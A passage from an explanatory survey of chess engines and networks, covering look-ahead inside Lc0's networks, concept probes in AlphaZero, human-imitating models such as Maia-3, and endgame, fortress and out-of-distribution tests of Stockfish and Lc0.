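preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives move m, and c is the value of a term such as king safety. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that adds 20 points of safety and 30 percent to an attack that costs 30 points, its preference for safety is 14 − 9, or +5. The early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king, while the late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

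They then used positions from ordinary play to work out which change in the activations would strengthen each preference, and shifted the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the weight T82 gave to the opponent's threats in layer 13, just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

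The steering result supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, because the same setting also solved 34 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published rates imply that about 450 of the 1,140 puzzles T82 failed were forgotten, meaning that an earlier layer had solved them, and that nearly half of the 519 new solutions were to puzzles no layer had solved. Part of the gain must therefore come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. In ordinary games the final layer adds about 600 rating points.

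T82 learned its policy from the choices of a search, so its training might have taught it to avoid these moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with its original settings. The search gave the winning move 93.1 percent of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network probably avoided these moves because they are bad in most positions.

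In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, T82's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move its policy chose. A program that compared the two values would usually have preferred the winning move, so one ply of explicit search can correct many of these mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that the same override explains why the right move was so often BT4's second choice, but they didn't examine BT4's layers to confirm it.

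### A pawn that should not matter

Lin and colleagues traced one such mistake in BT4. They trained simpler substitutes for the network's components. These substitutes break the network's computation into features, each of which responds to something specific, such as an enemy knight or a square that a bishop attacks. They could then remove or copy a feature and see how the choice of move changed.

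In the mate in one that BT4 missed, the white queen captures on h7 with the support of a bishop on d3. Three features carried the information that the bishop covers h7. Strongly suppressing them cut the probability BT4 gave the mating move from 28.8 percent to 0.7 percent. Another feature, which marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, was correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent. BT4 was therefore using the right facts about attack and defence.

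BT4 was also influenced by White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 percent, and removing only the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues concluded that BT4 overvalued its defensive resources and became less sensitive to the win. This is a single position that the researchers chose, but it shows that a forced win can be just one of many factors in the network's choice of move, when it should decide the choice.

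### Networks trained to predict what comes next

Nobody trained T82 or BT4 to look ahead, so any look-ahead in them is a by-product of learning to choose moves. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network, DiffuSearch, specifically to look ahead. They trained it on lines that Stockfish recommended. Given a position, DiffuSearch generates the next four moves and the three positions between them. It starts with blanks and fills them in over 20 steps, and at each step it can revise the first move in light of the rest of the line. It then plays the first move.

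The researchers compared it with other transformers of the same size, about 7 million parameters. With 100,000 training games the results were:

| Program | Rating in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Policy and value networks with MCTS, 100 simulations | 1469 | 20.7% |
| Predicted score of each legal move | 1521 | 24.3% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% |

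In a smaller test, DiffuSearch beat the policy network only when it predicted future positions as well as future moves. It matched Stockfish's choice of move 41 percent of the time with the positions and 15 percent without them, compared with 22 percent for the policy network. An ordinary transformer trained to write out the same moves and positions in order reached 27 percent, so DiffuSearch's repeated revision of its predictions also helped.

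The comparison with MCTS is poor evidence about search in strong engines. The value network was so weak that playing from it alone earned a rating of 1078, and a search guided by inaccurate evaluations gains little. DiffuSearch also solved far fewer puzzles than the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which solved 95 percent and has nearly 40 times as many parameters. By the definitions used here, DiffuSearch looks ahead but does not search, because it generates a single continuation and never compares it with others. Its results show that a network can learn to use predicted positions, and that doing so greatly helps a small network.

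### How much ordinary play depends on it

Researchers found the look-ahead in T82 by studying positions where it was most likely to occur. In the discussion under the post, Jenner noted that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. On the evidence so far, T82 uses information about specific future moves in some difficult tactical positions, but nobody has shown that it searches. p.b. ruled out calculation as a substantial part of the network's strength. Jenner thought it quite plausible that calculation accounts for a small part, but did not think p.b.'s problems could settle the question.

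Maia-3 imitates human players and takes a rating as one of its inputs, so the same network can play like a beginner or an expert. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off the network's attention heads one at a time to find the depth at which their influence was centred. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this centre deeper by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces. The shift was similar for mates in one, two and three. This hints that the extra skill did not come from calculating further, which should have produced a larger shift for longer mates. Maia-3 is a small network with eight layers that learned from human games, so the result is weak evidence about Lc0.

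Jenner guessed in the interview with Filan that some look-ahead runs in every position, because a network probably cannot switch it off completely, but that heuristics are often enough to choose the move. If so, disabling the look-ahead in those positions would not change the move.

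## What do chess networks know, and how does it compare with human knowledge?

Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players do, as Carlson (2026) recounts in *Matilda*. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon traced the masters' advantage to perception. They showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Stronger players placed far more pieces correctly when the position came from a real game, but lost almost all of this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. The masters' advantage therefore comes from recognising familiar arrangements, not from better memory in general. Recognition brings the right moves to mind, much as a policy network suggests moves to a search.

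It is harder to establish whether stronger players also look further ahead. Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to measure how far someone has calculated, while simple laboratory tasks limit how far anyone can plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used a game of intermediate complexity, a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search model to people's moves and used it to estimate how deeply each person planned. Estimated depth increased with skill and with time per move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses the model and estimates that experienced players search to an average depth of about five.

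Recognition and calculation seem to improve together. According to SciTechDaily, researchers studying another game concluded that better planning comes from recognising patterns faster and more accurately, which presumably leaves more time to look ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes that game as relatively simple, so the results may not carry over fully to chess. Chess players, especially stronger ones, think longer in positions where calculation helps more.

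### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers can examine a network's knowledge more directly than a person's, because they can read all of its activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned only from its own games. They wrote each concept as a function of the position. One function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others are Stockfish 8's hand-written scores for material, king safety and mobility.

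They then trained a probe to predict each concept from the activations in one layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the layer's 16,384 activations, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. A penalty kept most weights at or near zero, so the probe could do little computation of its own. The researchers trained the probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during a million training steps. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

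The arrangement of the pieces already determines how safe each king is, so the network cannot add information about a position, only make it easier for a simple formula to read. For most concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, and scores rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, they usually climbed through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the study's preprint (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that a probe on layer 10 predicted Stockfish 8's total score with a test score above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards.

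The probe's largest errors on that total score included 12 positions where it favoured White far more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its quiescence search, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take them into account.

The researchers predicted the network's value output from the concepts to find out which ones go with a high or low value. Material and space had a measurable influence after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no measurable influence until after 8,000 steps, and their influence grew substantially only from 32,000. When the researchers predicted the value from piece counts alone, the relative values of the pieces settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

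Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, found a similar order of learning by watching games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. The version trained for 16,000 steps lost material in exchanges that the 32,000-step version judged correctly. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king, and by 128,000 steps AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

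The agreement between Kramnik and the probes makes the sequence more credible, but a probe may detect some other quantity that usually accompanies a concept. The researchers could not easily rule this out by changing the board, because changing one concept also changes others. For example, removing the threat to a queen that is pinned to its king changes other features of the position too. The researchers' concepts also explained little of what the later layers do.

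### Two histories of the opening

McGrath and colleagues also compared how first moves changed over AlphaZero's training and over the history of human chess. They measured variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely choices. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, or 4.32 bits, and narrowed to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. In recorded human games, variety grew from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone pushed the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits, or between three and four moves, by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human games come from many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include those it played as a beginner.

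AlphaZero's preferences also depended on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black can reply with a pawn to a6 or a knight to f6, and many experts today consider the moves equally good. Two of four runs gave the pawn move probabilities of 86 and 89 percent, while the other two gave the knight move 89 and 93 percent. A strong preference in one network may therefore be an accident of its training rather than evidence that the move is better.

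### Teaching grandmasters something new

The probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

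v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a rejected one. The list v then represents something that is more present in the better plan. Of all the lists that met the condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, to keep the concept simple.

The researchers discarded most of the concepts they found. They tested whether each concept was useful by training an early version of AlphaZero on examples of it. This version had chosen the same move as the final one in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. The test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. To test for novelty, they took 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Because the novelty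 test only compares the two sets of games, a concept that passes may still occur in human games. The test also cannot detect ideas that grandmasters know but rarely play.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn move to h6, then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. Chess players have long provoked weaknesses in this way, but Schut and colleagues considered the combination with a long-term queen sacrifice new.

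The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint). Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

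| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players' puzzle scores rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than reported.

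A larger problem is that no grandmaster tried both sets of puzzles without the lessons. The second set may have been easier, or the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players of this level are harder to prime, and they call the study a proof of concept. New puzzles on a concept the grandmasters had not studied would have helped separate learning from priming. The experiment with the early AlphaZero did include a control, and training on a concept's examples helped much more than training on random positions. The evidence that the concepts can be taught to another network is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people learned them.

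### Networks that imitate people

AlphaZero plays for the best result against a perfect opponent, but people also consider the clock, their energy and their actual opponent. Schut and colleagues note that a player in a drawn position may complicate it, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. Networks trained on human games can learn such habits. Monroe and colleagues trained the policy network Maia-3 on blitz games from Lichess. Its input is the two players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it.

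Researchers usually judge these models by how often their most probable move is the one the person played. The standard test uses 884,049 positions from blitz games, leaving out the first ten moves and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Searches? | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
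| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |

No model could predict human moves with 100 percent accuracy, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Including earlier positions in the input improved Maia-3's predictions substantially, although those positions hardly affect which move is best. They probably help because people follow plans that their previous moves reveal.

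*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compares Marcus's own model, Chessbook-1, with Maia-3 and the 5.6-billion-parameter Allie 2.0 on games played in September 2026, after all three had finished training. On 28,000 blitz positions the models were practically tied. Allie 2.0 predicted the human move 57.5 percent of the time, and the other two 57.3 percent. On positions from games at all speeds, Allie 2.0 was about a percentage point ahead in most rating groups. Marcus chose the tests and uses Chessbook-1 in a product, but the results don't favour it on accuracy. Stockfish, limited to each player's rating, matched the human move only 24 to 40 percent of the time, so matching a player's strength is very different from predicting their moves.

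### What search adds to the predictions

Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer, but search raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 1,800 of the 884,049 positions. This small gain does not mean that people rarely calculate. Blitz leaves little time for calculation, and Allie's search evaluates positions with a network trained on human games, which may repeat the policy's mistakes. The policy also learned from moves that people chose partly by calculating, so it may already reproduce the results of their calculation.

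A stronger search made more difference in predicting the best players' moves. Carlson gave Stockfish's scores for Maia-3's 16 most probable moves to a small network that adjusts their probabilities. In blitz games between players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Paired training runs with and without the scores indicated that the gain came from Stockfish rather than from the extra training data. Below 2800 the gains were very small, but Carlson had supplied few Stockfish scores for those players, so the result is little evidence of how much they calculate.

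Carlson attributes the improvement to human calculation, because Stockfish's scores helped most where Maia-3's favourite move failed tactically and the player avoided it. But a master who recognised the danger at a glance would have made the same choice, so the scores can't establish that the player calculated. Cheating could also explain some of the improvement. Accounts that Lichess had marked as bots or rule-breakers supplied 76 to 98 percent of the data from players rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them, and any engine users the site had not caught would still be in the sample.

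## How do engines do in endgames and studies where the right answer is known?

In most positions nobody knows the best move, so researchers can only compare one engine's evaluation with another's. Tablebases give the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including kings, so researchers can count an engine's mistakes there directly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reserves the term "perfect play" for choosing an optimal move from every legal position. An engine can win nearly all its games without meeting this standard.

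### Working backwards from mate

A program that builds a tablebase starts at the end of the game. For king and rook against king, it works like this:

1. It lists every legal position with these pieces, both with White to move and with Black to move.
2. It marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
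4. It repeats step 3 until a pass marks nothing new. The positions that remain are draws.

Each pass reaches positions one ply further from mate, so the table also records how long every win takes. The longest win with king and rook against king takes 16 moves.

Captures and promotions turn one ending into another, so a program that builds endgame tables needs the tables for those later endings first. According to Lichess' *Op1*, solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires first solving 175 other eight-piece endings, because a pawn can promote to any of four pieces. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. The seven-piece Syzygy tables have been available since 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*. In February 2026 Lichess added tables for the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and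 a black pawn block each other on the same file. These positions are 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games, and their tables fill 63 tebibytes.

Some of these wins are too long for any search to find. *Eight-piece tablebases* mentions a seven-piece position in which mate takes 545 moves.

Researchers usually count a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. An engine that takes 30 moves to deliver a mate in ten has made no mistake by this measure. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applied the same idea to human games.

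### Lc0 against the tables

Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), tested Lc0 on nine endings with three or four pieces, using every position in which a wrong move could change the result. They compared two networks from the same training run, an early one with a self-play rating of 1717 and a late one rated 3062. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

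| Network | Policy only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Late | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The late network made fewer mistakes without search than the early network made with search. Search still cut the late network's mistakes by a factor of about 67, from 47,581 to 714. In the three-piece endings, the late network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with it.

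The remaining mistakes were more common in unusual positions. In queen against rook, only 3.4 percent of the positions are draws. The late network's policy made mistakes in 2 percent of the draws and 0.15 percent of the wins. It also made more mistakes in positions with an uncommon distance from mate. Such positions may have been rare in training, which would explain the pattern, but Haque and colleagues did not check the training games.

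Search sometimes made Lc0's choice of move worse. In one position White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, because both pawns can then promote on the same move and White, who moves next, can mate or win the new queen. The policy gave this move 35.6 percent and a king move that only draws 34.8 percent. But the value network rated the king move higher, so a search of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. Lc0 settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations, when its tree was deep enough to show the win.

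### Stockfish and Lc0 on the same positions

Sadmine, Husna and Müller ran a similar test on both engines in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), using 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish's moves changed the result in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Lc0.

This comparison has a serious design problem. The researchers describe it as a test of the two engines' policy networks, but Stockfish has no policy network, and the paper doesn't explain how they got a "policy" move from Stockfish.

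They also set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make them equally strong. For Stockfish 15.1, 2850 is the highest setting of a handicap that makes the engine sometimes play a move it doesn't rate best. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) used the same kind of handicap in its games, with requested ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500. The handicap may have caused some of Stockfish's endgame mistakes. Lc0 was probably not at its best either. In queen against queen, its policy spoiled 1.57 percent of won positions, about five times the rate Haque and colleagues had measured.

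The averages also depend on the choice of endings. Half of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came from two endings, rook against pawn, and bishop and knight against pawn. Without those two, Stockfish's error rate is 0.90 percent and Lc0's is 1.09 percent, whereas Stockfish's is the higher of the two when all endings are included.

In queen and rook against pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87 percent of the positions Stockfish misplayed and 57.5 percent of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues found this worrying because White could simply take the pawn, but doing so can leave Black without a legal move, which is stalemate and a draw. Stalemate probably explains these mistakes, since few other errors could spoil such a large advantage, but the researchers did not test this.

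In four sets of positions where Lc0 and Stockfish had differed most, searching 400 nodes sharply reduced both engines' mistakes and narrowed the gap between them, although Lc0 still made fewer. Comparing the engines at equal node counts favours Lc0, because Stockfish normally examines far more positions in the same time.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because both engines' networks have since changed. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) added a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, but still used the 2021 version of Lc0. Lc0 had much more trouble with draws than with wins, and more search again helped a great deal.

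A newer test suggests that Stockfish's remaining mistakes rarely change the results of its games. In the TalkChess forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a participant matched Stockfish against a copy that could consult the tables for up to six pieces. In 50,000 fast games, the version without tables scored 49.8 percent, or 1.3 Elo points less than its opponent, with a margin of error of 1.5. The test did not count mistakes, though, and many of the games must have been decided before only six pieces were left.

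Counting moves that change the result also misses failures to make progress. An engine can keep a position won on every move and never win it, as searchless networks do when they drift. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes a case in an engine that searches. With king and rook against king, Rybka, the highest-rated engine of 2006, gave every won position the same score of 4.92 when it searched four plies or more, so its scores did not show which moves brought mate closer. At ten plies, it failed to win 19 of 100 games against a perfect defender within the fifty-move limit. At two plies, its scores rose as the game went on, and it won every game from randomly chosen positions.

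A small network in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) had similar trouble in this ending. An AI model had worked out the network's weights directly instead of training them. The network forced mate against one perfect defender from 61.8 percent of positions, but against every possible defence from only 8.7 percent, so testing against a single opponent, even a perfect one, can miss many failures.

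### Fortresses

In a fortress, one side has a large material advantage but cannot win, because the defender can hold a barrier indefinitely. In an example from Guid and Bratko, White can capture a queen with a knight, and every leading engine of the time did so. Black then recaptures and closes the position with pawn moves, and White cannot break through despite having a queen against a bishop. White should have declined the queen and won a pawn by slowly manoeuvring the king and knight.

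Searching deeper doesn't reveal that the position is a draw, because every line ends in another position with the same extra material. Rybka's score for this fortress stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. The fifty-move rule eventually makes the game a draw, but only after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, and the stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn.

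Guid and Bratko used a constant score as a warning sign of a fortress, since the score of a won position normally rises with search depth. In all 12 fortresses they took from an endgame manual, the scores of Rybka and another engine, Houdini, stopped changing much beyond a certain depth. But the score can also stay constant in a won position. In one example, White can break through by giving up two of the three remaining pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice in a normal search of up to 30 plies. When the researchers made it calculate an exact score for every move, which takes much longer, it ranked the sacrifice first at 17 plies.

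A network trained on game results can learn that certain blocked structures end in draws, whatever the material. Monroe and Chalmers gave their largest transformer a position from the game in which Lc0 held a fortress against Stockfish. Without search, the transformer assigned a 92.8 percent probability to the only drawing move, king to g7.

That example was hand-picked, and learned judgement does worse on a broader test. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions for *Diversifying AI*, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions. The best known is by the physicist Roger Penrose. In it, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White's king is safe on light squares. An engine solved a position if its estimate after searching was within 0.25 of the true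 result, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1.

| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

Stockfish searched for 2 or 20 minutes per move, and AlphaZero used 1 million or 100 million simulations. A hundred times as much search raised AlphaZero's score by only about four percentage points. At least 38 of the positions are draws, so a program that labeled every position a draw would have beaten all three engines.

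The amount of extra material seems to make Stockfish misjudge Penrose's position. A web version recognised the draw with only one of the bishops on the board but not with two, although the second bishop doesn't change the result.

AlphaZero could learn these positions by training on them. Zahavy and colleagues started half the training games of a faster, weaker version from their puzzle positions, without giving it the answers, and its score rose from 3.6 to 96.2 percent. In a separate run, it solved 15 of 17 new variations on the types of position it had trained on, but only 2 of the 17 when the researchers left the Penrose position and its variations out of training. It had learned particular blockades more than the general idea of a fortress.

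Stockfish's developers have mainly changed its search. *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025), from the testing site Next Chess Move (NCM), records an improvement in detecting stalemate, which quiescence search normally doesn't check for because doing so would slow it down. The Stockfish team says that correction history and other changes in version 18 make the engine evaluate fortresses "significantly better". Presumably, as the fifty-move count runs down, the search returns scores closer to a draw than the network's, and correction history applies the difference to similar positions. Version 19 dropped a second, smaller network used for lopsided positions because Stockfish played worse when relying on it. The team gave no results on a set of fortresses, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

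### Plaskett's Puzzle

An endgame study is a composed position with a forced solution. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created this one, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett made it famous at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked it out while taking a break in the park.

White is well behind in material. The solution starts with knight checks on f6 and h5, followed by a bishop check on c2 that lets Black's king take the knight. White then promotes a pawn and eventually forces mate. In the original version, Black can escape the mate, although White still wins. Starting a black knight on h8 instead of g5 corrects this.

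Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Lc0.

| Engine and position | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, original | Depth 30, 1 minute | Winning move not in its top five |
| Stockfish, original | Depth 39, 18 minutes | Winning move first, at +3.99 |
| Stockfish, corrected | Depth 37, 24 minutes, 1.9 billion nodes | Mate in 15 |
| Lc0, corrected | 60 million nodes | Winning move fourth, at −5.60 |
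| Lc0, corrected, first move given | 5.5 million nodes | Finds the mate |
| Stockfish, corrected, first move given | About 500 million nodes | Finds the mate |

The mate is 30 plies deep, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of 37. The bishop check loses a knight, so it probably comes late in the move order, where late-move reductions make Stockfish search it less deeply.

Before any search, Lc0's policy gave the winning first move a prior probability of 7.4 percent, against 15.8 percent for a knight capture on e3. The search widened that gap, spending 92.5 percent of its nodes on the capture and 7.4 percent on the winning move. The winning move still received about 4.4 million nodes, not far short of the 5.5 million Lc0 needed when it started from the position after that move. If the move had kept its 7.4 percent share, a search of about 74 million nodes might have been enough.

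The first move was therefore only part of the problem. Lc0's preferred line included the two knight checks but then promoted the pawn immediately, missing the bishop sacrifice. Under the MCTS selection rule, a low prior and a poor early value both keep a move's visits low, and the sacrifice looks bad until the search finds the whole mate. Small shares of visits also multiply along a line. If a win depends on three moves that each receive 5 percent of the visits to the position before them, a search of 60 million nodes leaves only 7,500 for the position after the third, even if no visits are lost to other Black replies.

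Based on the two engines' speeds at a TCEC event, Maharaj and colleagues estimated that Lc0's 60 million nodes represented about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish used. They saw Lc0's success from the second move as a sign of strength because it needed about 90 times fewer nodes than Stockfish, but by their own conversion it used about 12 times as much computation. This is only one puzzle, composed to defy ordinary judgement, and both engines have since improved.

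Haque, Husna and colleagues found a similar case in Go. They tested KataGo, a strong Go program built on AlphaZero's method, on endgames with exact mathematical solutions. In one position, its policy gave the only winning move a probability of 10 percent, and a search of 200,000 nodes never chose that move.

In a forced line, Stockfish may undervalue a sacrifice for a long time, but extra depth eventually corrects this. In a fortress, extra depth may change almost nothing, because Stockfish evaluates every position it reaches incorrectly. Lc0 can evaluate a familiar fortress correctly with very little search, but it may neglect a winning move if its policy gives the move a low probability and the benefit appears only at the end of a long line. If Stockfish reports a large advantage that stops growing with depth, the position may be a fortress. If Lc0 dismisses a sacrifice, an analyst can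 play the move on the board to make Lc0 search the consequences.

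## Does learned skill hold in unfamiliar positions and against opponents seeking weaknesses?

A search works the same way in every legal position, even one that has never occurred before, because it generates moves and recognises checkmate from the rules. Learned judgement may be unreliable in unfamiliar positions, because training fits a network to the positions in its data and does not check its output on others. For example, AlphaZero had trouble with kinds of fortress missing from its training.

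Most engines fall between these extremes. A search that stops before the end of the game relies on its evaluation function, so an engine with a learned evaluation also misjudges some kinds of positions that were rare in its training data. Search can correct these errors only if it reaches positions that the evaluation judges correctly. Researchers look for such weaknesses by testing a program on out-of-distribution positions, meaning positions of a kind absent from its training data, or by training an opponent to steer the program into positions that it misjudges.

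### Boards the network has never seen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled which positions their network saw in training. They removed two kinds of position from ChessBench, a dataset of positions scored by Stockfish. Both kinds arise only when a pawn promotes. In one, a side has more pieces of one type than the usual limit, such as three queens. In the other, a side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. This removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. The network chooses from 1,968 possible moves and can choose an illegal one, so the test also measures how well it learned the rules.

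They compared its choices with those of Stockfish 17, searching to a nominal depth of 20 plies, on about 1,000 positions of each kind.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles of the two removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
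| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops must start on opposite colours. The next set of positions drops those two conditions. In the last set, designed as an extreme case, White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone king.

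On puzzles with boards unlike any in its training, the network made only four illegal moves. All four were with pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose the king. It handled the other 338 puzzles that contained a pin correctly. This is good evidence that it had learned how pieces move rather than memorized which moves go with which boards. Still, a 97 percent rate of legal moves means an illegal move about once in every 33 positions, which is poor for anyone who knows the rules.

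It is harder to tell how well the network played, because agreement with Stockfish is a crude measure. Two strong searches often prefer different moves. The researchers found that Stockfish 17 agreed with Stockfish 16, which had supplied the dataset's moves, on only 63 of 100 ordinary positions, so the network's 56 percent is close to the most it could have achieved. A side with three queens also usually has many winning moves, and choosing a different one does no harm. The puzzles are a fairer test because only one move is good, and the network did almost as well on them with unfamiliar boards as with ordinary ones.

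The same problem affects the crowded boards. White is so far ahead that many moves probably win, so the 2 percent figure does not show how often the network spoiled the win. But a random choice among 50 legal moves would match Stockfish just as often.

The starting positions show habit more clearly. The network pushed its queen's pawn or queen's bishop's pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, or 72 percent. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28 percent and chose among many others in the rest. The best pawn move in Chess960 depends on which pieces stand behind the pawns, but the network mostly played the openings of ordinary chess regardless. Its move was often among Stockfish's top ten, but this means little because a starting position has at most about 20 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten about half the time.

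### Whole games, and a change of goal

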